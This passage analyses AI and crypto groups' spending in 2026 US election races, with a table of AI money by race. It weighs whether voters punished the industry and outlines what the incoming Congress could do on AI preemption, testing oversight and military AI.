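*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that by the day after the election, news organizations had called 12 competitive races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money, and the side those groups supported had lost nine. The combined figures overstate the AI industry's losses. Crypto and AI groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but about $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, where Brown regained a seat in the Senate. AI groups had spent in nine of the 12 races.

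| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan, Senate | $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Democrat |
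| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for the Republican, in the primary, and $612,000 against her later | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Republican |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against the Republican and $977,000 for the Democrat | Democrat |

Some of the money came from groups that do not oppose strict rules. Public First supported the Republican who lost in Alabama and the one who won in Nebraska, and opposed the Republican who lost in Colorado. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, provided most of the AI money spent in Michigan, Maine and Iowa.

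### Whether voters punished the industry

In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* argues that technology companies' spending hurt the candidates they supported. The table offers little support for this claim. AI groups backed the Republican in eight of the nine races and lost seven of those eight. In the ninth, Colorado, they backed the Democrat and won. A turn against Trump's party, unrelated to AI, could explain nearly all of these results.

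Public First's results also give no clear sign that voters punished opponents of AI regulation. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, and Public First's did not clearly do better than Leading the Future's. Other wealthy donors also did badly. Elon Musk's candidate for the Senate in Texas lost, as did two billionaires running for office themselves, according to Gioino (2026) in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*.

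South Carolina offers the best evidence of a backlash. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Annie Andrews, a Democrat and former pediatrician, defeated Senator Darline Graham there. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, according to Stan; White gives a somewhat lower figure. The data center industry's first election spending also supported Graham, according to Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026). Andrews used a website named *Data Center Darline* (2026) to tell voters who was paying for her opponent's advertisements.

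A national swing can't fully explain that result, because Graham ran about 10 points behind the Republican candidate for governor on the same ballot. But Gioino (2026), in *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night*, describes other reasons voters might have supported that candidate and not Graham. She had never held office before the governor appointed her to her late brother's seat. Trump had lobbied for the appointment, and some Republicans resented it enough to organize a write-in campaign for a rival. The industry also spent so much on Graham partly because she was already struggling, so her defeat is weak evidence that its money hurt her.

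The data center votes are better evidence of hostility to the industry, since no candidate's party or personality could affect them. But a town is most likely to hold such a vote when opponents have already organized. Voters may also have been thinking about electricity bills, water or noise, and would not necessarily have a view on testing frontier models. AI still ranked only 29th among 39 issues in a June survey of voters that Rogelberg cites.

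The election weakened the threat that Fairshake's method depends on. Brown returned to the Senate despite the money spent against him, and El-Sayed won in Michigan after calling for a ban on superintelligence. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Lawmakers who want to regulate AI now have less reason to think that doing so will end their careers, though most have not yet faced a campaign like the one against Bores.

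### What the new Congress can do from January 2027

Democratic leaders will decide which AI bills reach a House vote, so Republicans can no longer bring a bill overriding state laws to the floor on their own. Steve Scalise, the outgoing House majority leader, had told CNBC that overriding those laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead his party's work on AI, said both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing". That leaves room for a bargain like the FRONTIER Act's, in which developers take on duties in return for one national standard. Both super PAC networks could accept that in principle, but they would fight over how strict the duties should be.

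Such a law would still need Republican support, because Democrats lack the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and Trump could veto whatever passed. A ban on superintelligence is therefore very unlikely before 2029, although Bernie Sanders will have at least one Senate ally for it in El-Sayed. Manny Rutinel, who won in Colorado, has experience with a narrower kind of law because he sponsored his state's AI act.

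Some members of Congress who worked on AI rules are leaving. Susan Collins of Maine, who helped strip the ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill, lost her seat. So did Bill Huizenga of Michigan, who led the House version of the Chip Security Act. Supporters of a bipartisan bill will have to find other Republicans to replace them.

Committee chairs in Congress don't need Trump's signature to subpoena the testing framework that the White House has refused to publish, or to call officials to testify about whether any model has failed. They can also ask the Pentagon how it uses frontier models in operations and what it plans to change in Directive 3000.09.

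The Senate has additional power over military AI because it confirms senior officers. The nominee to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command will probably reach the new Senate early in 2027, and senators could delay the confirmation until the Pentagon explains how it will test the command's weapons. They could also restore money for the independent testing office through the next defense bill, which Trump would find harder to veto than a separate AI bill.
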